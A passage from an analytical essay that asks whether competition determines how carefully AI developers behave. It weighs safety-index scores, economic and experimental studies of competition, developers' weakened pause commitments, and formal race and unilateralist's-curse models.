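National law appears to explain much of the difference in scores. The five American companies in the index average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Grouping the nine companies by country accounts for 53 percent of the variation in their scores, although random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. The Chinese companies also trail in capability and publish less, so the law may explain only part of the gap. The American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, even though they work under much the same laws.

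The last explanation, that safety sells, raises a problem for the argument from variation. Suppose two identical developers share a market of 100 customers. Sixty want the newest model at once, and 40 will buy only a carefully tested one. If both rush, they split the 60 and get 30 each. If one switches to careful testing, it gets all 40 and its rival gets the 60. Neither then has a reason to change, because the careful developer would drop to 30 by rushing and the fast one would drop to 20 by slowing down.

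So two companies in the same position can behave differently purely for money. Strictly speaking, their position still doesn't determine their conduct, because the market doesn't determine which of them becomes the careful one. But this gives little support to the idea that founders' values shape the industry. On this account, if Anthropic had not become the careful company, another developer would have had a good commercial reason to do so.

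This could explain Anthropic's detailed safety policies and its willingness to publish, since customers can see both. It is a weaker explanation for delaying a model that customers have never used. It is also a weaker explanation for Anthropic's support for laws that would make its rivals more careful, because a company that profits from being safer than its rivals should want them to stay less safe. Such laws can still benefit Anthropic, though, by raising its rivals' costs.

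Together, the five explanations can fit almost any pattern. If each circumstance is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. A determinist who can use all five could assign nearly every developer a different combination, and then no difference in conduct would count against the strict claim. To avoid this, determinists would have to say in advance which circumstances matter and in which direction.

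### How much the differences should change anyone's mind

A difference in conduct is strong evidence of choice if it would be surprising without choice. Suppose someone thinks strict determinism and real choice are equally likely, and suppose the probability of seeing about this much variety is 0.9 if developers have a choice. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities.

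If the developers' positions are unequal, determinism also makes the variety fairly likely, say 0.6. The probability of choice then becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

If the developers' positions were equal, determinism would make the variety very unlikely, say 0.1, and the probability of choice would become

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90.

The same differences therefore raise belief in choice from 50 percent to 60 percent if the developers' positions are unequal, or to 90 percent if they are similar. Someone who isn't sure which is true should end up in between. With a 70 percent chance that the positions are unequal, the probability of the differences under determinism is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and belief in choice rises to 67 percent.

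Developers differ in their releases, safety policies and lobbying, but repeating the calculation for each difference would be a mistake because the three may not be independent evidence. The same few companies produced them all, and the same circumstances could explain them. If Meta's advertising money explains its open weights, it may also explain why Meta opposed a law that would have burdened open models. If the three were independent, and each as strong as in the unequal case, they would raise belief in choice to 77 percent.

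The result also depends on the starting belief. A determinist who initially gave choice a 20 percent probability would raise it to 27 percent if the developers' positions are unequal and to 69 percent if they are equal. People with very different starting beliefs can therefore agree that the most useful evidence would be differences between developers in nearly the same position.

### Comparing like with like

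Anthropic and OpenAI are probably the most closely matched pair. Both are American public benefit corporations near the frontier that keep their best models closed and have no parent company to support them. In the AI Safety Index they are 0.38 points apart, while the average pair of companies is 1.0 points apart. This favours determinism, since much of the variety disappears once the circumstances are similar. But the two companies took opposite sides on SB 1047, and only Anthropic postponed training without an incident prompting it. Their circumstances also differ in ways that might matter, such as their customers and Anthropic's stock market listing.

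A better version of this test would use an event that affects both companies on the same day, so that neither chooses the timing. For example, if outside researchers published an attack that got past the safeguards of both companies' models, an observer could record how long each company took to restrict access and what it told users.

Another test is to follow one developer and see whether it becomes less careful as its rivals catch up, as the race model predicts. Other things also change over time, so the test needs a second developer whose rank stays the same. Suppose the first developer leads and tests its models for ten weeks, then cuts this to seven after a rival overtakes it, while the second goes from six weeks to five over the same period. The first developer cut three weeks and the second cut one, so the loss of rank accounts for about two weeks of the first developer's cut.

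Anthropic's record is a rough test of this idea. It withheld Mythos when it was well ahead and postponed pretraining when it was not, so there is no obvious sign that it became less careful after losing its large lead. But the two decisions are hard to compare, because one was about release and the other about training, and between them Anthropic had a series of security incidents and took in a lot of new money.

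Changes of leadership would test the strict claim most directly, because it implies that swapping managers makes no difference. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, found a way to study this in ordinary companies. They followed slightly more than 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies, usually for about five years at each. They then estimated

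*y*<sub>*it*</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *βX*<sub>*it*</sub> + *λ* + *ε*<sub>*it*</sub>

where *y* is a policy of company *i* in year *t*, such as how many other companies it buys. The term *α* covers whatever affected all companies that year, *γ* covers whatever is permanently different about the company, and *X* covers its changing finances. Whatever a manager brings to both companies ends up in *λ*, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder.

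Managers mattered, though much less than companies did. Company, year and finances already explained 91 percent of the variation in investment, and adding managers explained about five percentage points more. For acquisitions, adding managers explained 11 points more. The average company made 0.7 acquisitions a year. When managers are ranked by their effect on that number, the one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about 0.5 and the one at the 75th raised it by 0.44.

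Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether these changes had begun before the manager arrived. When they reran the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, the effect nearly vanished. This suggests that the managers played an active part in the changes. But a board that wants acquisitions may hire a manager known for making them, so Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have measured what managers cause. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, later examined whether the results can be replicated, so the exact figures need some caution.

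The same method can measure attitudes to risk. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, tracked managers who moved between companies and found that they help explain each company's exposure to systematic risk, the kind that affects the whole market. Attitudes to this risk are closer to care than acquisitions are, though the risk is still a financial one to shareholders and not a physical one to strangers.

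For AI developers, *y* could be the number of weeks between the end of training and release. Nine companies with few changes of chief executive are far too few for the statistics, but a single change could still be informative. OpenAI's board crisis nearly led to one, but Altman returned too soon. Observers should record a developer's testing times and release rules before its chief executive is replaced, and then find out whether the board hired the successor to change those practices.

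### A race between equals

Experimenters can put every competitor in the same position, which the AI industry can't do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play the heads of rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants. The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index, funded part of the research.

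In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

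Players had a strong temptation to play unsafe occasionally. At the 60 percent maximum, a player who did so once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize with less than a 7 percent risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose unsafe about 56 percent of the time at either level. The figure was 64 percent in a group with a 10 percent maximum, which the researchers added later. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

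The remaining results are more tentative because they come from a later search for other patterns in the data. The clearest pattern was imitation. After playing safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. In another model, which allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, but this link was weak in the fullest model.

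Falling behind, the effect named in the paper's title, has weaker support than imitation. After rounds in which both players had been safe, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. All the models left most of the variation in players' choices unexplained.

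In the first round, everyone within a group had the same rules and possible winnings, and nobody had yet seen a rival move, but some played safe and others didn't. Players in the same position therefore acted differently, contrary to the strict claim. In later rounds, rivals seem to have influenced what players did. Together, these results roughly fit the bounded claim.

Companies might not vary as much as the players did. A player can act on a whim, while a developer's release decision usually has to get past managers and lawyers, who may talk each other into whatever the market rewards. A player who lost missed out on a £2 prize, while a developer that loses to its rivals could go out of business. Unsafe play endangered only the person who chose it, whereas the worst AI accidents would mostly harm outsiders. Imitation may carry over to companies better than variety does, since OpenAI's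 safety framework already has a clause tied to its rivals' safeguards.

### What competition does to people and to garages

Every player in that experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) compared people with and without rivals in *Competition and moral behavior*. They asked research teams around the world to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. In one, people earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie.

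Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person in the competitive version would behave worse than a randomly chosen person in the other version about 52 percent of the time. There was no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest for quality.

The results also varied much more between designs than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. This variation makes it risky to draw conclusions about AI from any single experiment, including the race between paired players. It also counts against the idea that competition has one fixed effect on conduct. However, strangers competing online for small sums face far less pressure than a company with debts and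 shareholders.

The best evidence about real businesses comes from private garages in New York State that test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state fixes the price of the test, and a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return the following year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities to see whether those with more rivals nearby were more lenient.

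Each additional rival within about two city blocks raised a vehicle-testing facility's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, this amounts to passing one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. This suggests that the cause was competition for customers and not something else about crowded areas.

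Bennett and colleagues also found that the effect of competition depended on garages' circumstances. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. Its largest effect was to reduce the number of very strict garages. Competition seems to have lowered the upper limit on care, as a determinist would expect, and a similar effect on AI developers would narrow their room for choice.

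The garages' customers benefited from leniency while strangers breathed the pollution, and a customer who wants fewer refusals from a chatbot is in a similar position. But the garages were selling leniency itself, and they couldn't attract customers with a discount because the state fixed the price. An AI developer can also use price and quality to keep a customer who dislikes its safeguards. Newcomers to AI also aren't always the least careful. Anthropic was about a year old when it held back its chatbot in 2022.

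Carmakers are closer to AI developers in size. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the amount of competition. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar cars available to buyers. In their models, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. Volkswagen's cars could detect likely laboratory tests and run differently during them, so the official results looked fine.

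If competition makes AI developers less careful in the same way, the damage will probably appear first in work that outsiders can't see, such as testing models before release. The developers' published policies could then stay as different as they are now while their actual levels of care became more similar.

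## Whether the differences last, and which developers are missing

If competition removes differences between developers over time, the gaps between them should shrink. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The two latest, from December 2025 and July 2026, have eight companies in common.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the questionnaire |
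|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | December only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |

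The gap between the best and worst of these eight companies grew from 1.69 points in December to 2.19 in July. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, rose from 0.64 to 0.77. The top three companies' scores hardly changed, while four of the other five fell by more than any of the top three.

The comparison is rough, because the institute changed some of its indicators and reviewers between editions and only seven months separate the two sets of evidence. Disclosure also affects the comparison, since Meta, the only company that rose, had started answering the questionnaire, and xAI had stopped. But disclosure can't explain every change, because DeepSeek fell further than xAI without having answered either time.

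The top three companies' grades did converge in two categories, partly because Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell. For risk assessment, the institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B and Google DeepMind a C+ in December, then gave all three a C+ in July. For information sharing, Anthropic and OpenAI slipped slightly while Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B-.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same period, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause. The grades can therefore fail to reflect a change that many people consider the most important of the year.

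### Weaker promises to pause

Promises to pause matter most when keeping them would be expensive, so they are a good place to look for the effects of competition. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their earlier promises to pause unilaterally, in the words of the institute's summary. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025. It had said it wouldn't release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the new policy, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it releases a model with High capabilities, and while it is developing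 a model that has reached Critical.

In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it released the model in September. The old limit might have prevented the release, though OpenAI could have argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required higher levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

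This promise was weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had also left the higher safety levels largely undefined, so nobody could say exactly which safeguards it would need to avoid a pause.

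Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. It says of its recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A duty to delay remains in two situations, both of which depend on "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

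- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

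Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such models, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first duty doesn't apply, and one careless rival is enough to cancel the second. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is where a determinist would expect safety to suffer most.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its competitors didn't match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

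Anthropic also raised one of its danger thresholds. The old policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet this threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident about such judgements. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with the much higher threshold of compressing two years of progress into one.

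### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each developer's safety depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. That is close to what determinists believe. But Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction that competition would put it at too great a disadvantage if it kept its promise.

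Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And according to a report Anthropic cites from the research organisation RAND, some of the strongest protections against theft are "currently not possible" for any company. Competition still matters in this last case, because a company without rivals could wait until the protections became possible.

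Anthropic said it had implemented its third safety level unilaterally and "at reasonable costs". In the race model, *k* is the capability a developer gives up for each unit of safety. It was low for those safeguards, and Anthropic expects it to be higher for the next ones. If Anthropic is right, developers have had room to choose so far but will have less as their models become more dangerous.

In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic put more weight on its rivals, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

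According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer are worthless. Williams and Freund are less critical, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they say the company had let people believe the promise was binding, and that breaking such a promise would at least have attracted a lot of attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

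Williams and Freund defend the change by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a reason to play down how much danger its models added. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow.

In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In April, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes its own nonbinding safety goals. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*,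 it reached one of them in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

The weaker promise didn't lead to fewer delays. While the old one was in force, Anthropic's best-known delay for safety lasted less than a week. In the nine months after dropping it, the company withheld Mythos for about four months and put off pretraining by at least six weeks. No published promise required the second delay, though Anthropic (2026) had clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. These delays show that a company's promises can be a poor guide to what it will do, but they don't show that Anthropic had become more cautious, because the models of 2026 were more dangerous than earlier ones.

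### Converging upwards and downwards

Developers can become more alike because the careful ones relax or because the careless ones improve. On pause promises, the careful ones clearly relaxed, as four companies that had made such promises moved closer to the companies that never had.

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of other developers taking up a practice that one company had first. Anthropic was the only company with a framework in September 2023, and by March 2026 another 11 had adopted something similar. New laws in California and the European Union now push developers in the same direction, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices meet the requirements. Outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal work are also becoming more common, partly because of government pressure.

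A determinist can explain both trends by how much each commitment would hurt a company's competitive position. Publishing a framework does little harm, so companies can do it and still compete, while a promise to stop training could be ruinous. This explanation fits most of the evidence up to the summer of 2026. It fits less well with later events, when OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run and Anthropic postponed pretraining.

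The Hugging Face attack seems to have led OpenAI to tighten its policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Policies can therefore tighten after an accident as well as loosen under competition, so a trend measured over one calm year might not last.

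### The companies that are missing

A company counts as a frontier developer only if it builds AI on a very large scale, so any comparison of frontier developers leaves out those who chose not to or couldn't afford it. Researchers who decided in 2021 that advanced AI was too dangerous to build, for example, would not appear in any index. Their absence is weak evidence about competition, because they never tried to compete. A careful company that tried and failed would be much better evidence for determinism.

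Four well-known companies are candidates. The sums in the table are press reports or the companies' own announcements.

| | Money raised | What happened | Did caution play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models | No sign of it |
| Adept | About $415 million | In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues, and licensed its technology | No sign of it |
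| Character.AI | About $190 million | In August 2024 Google rehired its founders and paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence | Not at Character.AI, but possibly at Google |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Had released no product by the end of 2025 | Yes, by design |

Inflection made a friendly chatbot called Pi and trained a model that it claimed nearly matched GPT-4. One of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman, often warned about the dangers of AI, but the company isn't known to have held a model back, so it isn't a clear case of a careful company losing. It struggled because it had spent heavily on computing power and had no good way to make money from Pi.

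Adept, which was building AI agents that could use ordinary software, said that continuing to train its own models would have meant spending a lot of its attention on raising money. A company that neglected safety would have had the same problem.

Character.AI's story is better evidence for determinism, mainly because of what happened at Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas wanted to release a chatbot they had developed there, but Google reportedly refused, partly over safety and fairness. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let the public talk to invented characters. Three years later, Google paid billions of dollars in a deal that brought them back. Google therefore lost two leading researchers and a good deal of money because of its caution, but it stayed at the frontier. Character.AI gave up training its own large models, and parents later sued it over harm to teenagers,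 so its troubles were hardly due to excessive caution.

Safe Superintelligence is the only one of the four that made restraint its business plan. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta a few months later, but the company continued. Its fundraising shows that some investors will back a company that refuses to rush out products, but not that such a company can reach the frontier. Because it hasn't released a model, outsiders can't judge how careful it is.

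None of the three companies that left the race is known to have left because it was too careful, but three cases are too few to rule out much. If excessive caution caused a quarter of all such exits, there would still be a 42 percent chance that none of the three left for that reason.

### Who leaves and who gets funded

Selection can also act on a company's staff. If employees who worry about safety keep leaving, the company may become less careful while its name and published policies stay the same.

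Anthropic exists because of such a departure. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. More safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also resigned, told Fortune that summer that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the risks of highly advanced AI remained.

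But if the people who leave join another developer, the two developers can become more different. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, including 30 who care a lot about safety. If 20 of those 30 move from the first company to the second, the share who care a lot about safety falls to 12.5 percent at the first and rises to about 42 percent at the second, while the total number stays the same. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Moves like his can help explain why the two companies differ, and they wouldn't happen if safety researchers thought all developers were alike.

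The effect is different when people leave frontier development altogether. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

Growth may have changed Anthropic more than resignations have. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It had about 50 employees in summer 2022 and now has more than 5,000, so even if all 50 had stayed, they would make up only about 1 percent of the staff. Nolan cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic in recent months,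 which could make it harder to recruit people like its first employees. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company remains true to its original vision.

So far, investors don't seem to be forcing careful companies out of the market. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its public offering alone, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors also put $75 billion into SpaceX, which owns xAI, and xAI got an F for safety a month later. They have funded both kinds of company when they expected large profits. They haven't yet had to decide whether to keep funding a careful developer whose sales are falling.

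### Falling behind without dropping out

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the capabilities of AI models, the lead in AI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Only a few companies held the lead, and none of them went out of business after losing it. A developer that waits six weeks may well lose first place, but this record suggests it has a good chance of regaining it.

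In the race model, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. At the average rate, the lead would have changed about four times between the two editions of the safety index, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed in the same order with almost the same scores. This is awkward for determinists who rely on the model. They could reply that it predicts little care from anyone when leads are this short, and the highest grade is only a C+.

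Rich owners are one reason so few developers drop out. Meta fell behind in 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed many users. Zuckerberg responded by spending billions of dollars on new researchers and computing power, and Meta was back with Muse Spark a year later. xAI has also trailed the leaders at times, but it could draw on Musk's fortune and then on SpaceX. Inflection and Adept had no such owner, and larger companies hired away their leaders. Outside money protects careless developers as well as careful ones, so the survival of Meta and xAI suggests that weak selection has preserved low standards as well as high ones.

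Counting only today's eight developers understates how often companies exit, because of survivorship bias. A list of the main developers at the end of 2023 could easily have included Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as well as today's eight. By August 2024 those three, or 27 percent of the 11, had stopped competing to build the best models. Exit has therefore been rare among the richest companies and fairly common among those just below them, and the two groups differed mostly in how much money they had.

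Eight developers are very few to judge from, and the commercial race is only about four years old, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't exist when it began. If careful developers had started with half the market and their relative growth had been 10 percent lower each year, as in the earlier example, their share would have fallen to about 40 percent after four years. Such a slow decline would be very hard to notice among eight companies when one of them can grow by 45 percent in a single quarter.

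## Whether one developer's restraint changes the whole industry

A developer can be free to choose its own level of care and still have little influence on the overall risk from AI development. Suppose seven developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and an eighth, less careful one has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 16 percent. That total would fall only to 15 percent if one of the seven eliminated its risk entirely, but to 8 percent if the eighth became as careful as the other seven.

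Competitive determinism could therefore be false of every company and still roughly true of the industry, which fits Dafoe's point about scale. How much one developer's restraint helps depends on the kind of harm. A developer with a fifth of all users can prevent about a fifth of the harm that comes from chatbots giving bad medical advice. But if criminals need only one set of open weights to build a weapon, the least careful developer with a capable model largely determines the risk.

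### The unilateralist's curse

The least careful developer may have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether an action would do more good than harm. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm, and the country has had a plague of them ever since.

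Let *V* be the true value of the action, and suppose that *N* people each estimate it with an independent random error. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks it is positive is

1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>

where *F*(−*V*) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the action look good. Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, with *V* = −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so a single developer would release the model by mistake 16 percent of the time. With two developers the chance of a release is 29 percent, with four it is 50 percent, and with eight it is 75 percent.

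Real developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors probably aren't independent. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the figure for eight developers would be about 50 percent, which is still three times the figure for one.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so. One way to follow it is to act only when the estimated value of acting is above a threshold, which should rise with the number of people who could act. In their example, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If all four developers used a threshold of 1, the chance of the harmful release would fall from 50 percent to 9 percent. If only one did, it would fall to 42 percent.

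The curse can also prevent agreements. If a slowdown needs every developer's consent, the developer that thinks worst of the idea can block it, just as one permanent member can veto a UN Security Council resolution.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who defy a consensus are sometimes right, which is a good reason not to discourage all independent action. That reason has less force for irreversible steps such as releasing open weights.

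Nothing in this argument depends on competition. Eight charities with no interest in profit would face the same problem.

### Gan's model of a shared danger

Competition gives developers a further reason to go too fast. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a fixed share for research on more capable models, and uses the rest to serve customers. A larger share for capability research gets the developer to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

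A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three. They also compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half the industry's total value. Arriving early helps a developer win leadership but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

Each developer counts only part of the danger it adds, because it ignores its rivals' losses. Suppose three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and one of them could lower the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three by one percentage point if it slowed down for a month. The delay would save the three companies $30 billion in expected value, but the one that slowed down would get only $10 billion of this and bear the whole cost.

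Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, this hurdle is just the monthly discount rate, *r*. In a race, it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning. With Gan's figures, the hurdle in a race is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. That is 33 times the 0.25 percent under a common rule.

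| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with speed no help in winning the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

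A research share of 0.06 percent would not be a complete halt, because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months the total would be about 2,900 times as large, and 0.06 percent of it would be more than all the computing power the developer had at the start.

Gan also calculates what happens if only one developer adopts the 0.06 percent share. Its two rivals cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The fraction is similar for a milder limit. If one developer alone cuts its share to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

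By Gan's formulas, the developer that holds back finishes four years after its rivals, which take about 20 months, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent. The rivals slow down a little because each has, in effect, one fewer serious competitor. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one developer would instead make the others speed up.

These numbers depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both figures are judgements about a scenario. Gan also set *κ* so that racing developers would choose to put half their computing into research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, while the 69 months is the model's result.

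Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then allows a research share of 0.72 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. By Gan's formula, that share would stretch the takeoff period to about 48 months. The hurdle in a race is still about seven times as high as under a common rule. But if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* fits the assumed race, because developers would go faster than the race assumes even with no prize for speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, but Gan replies that these aren't specifically about development at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

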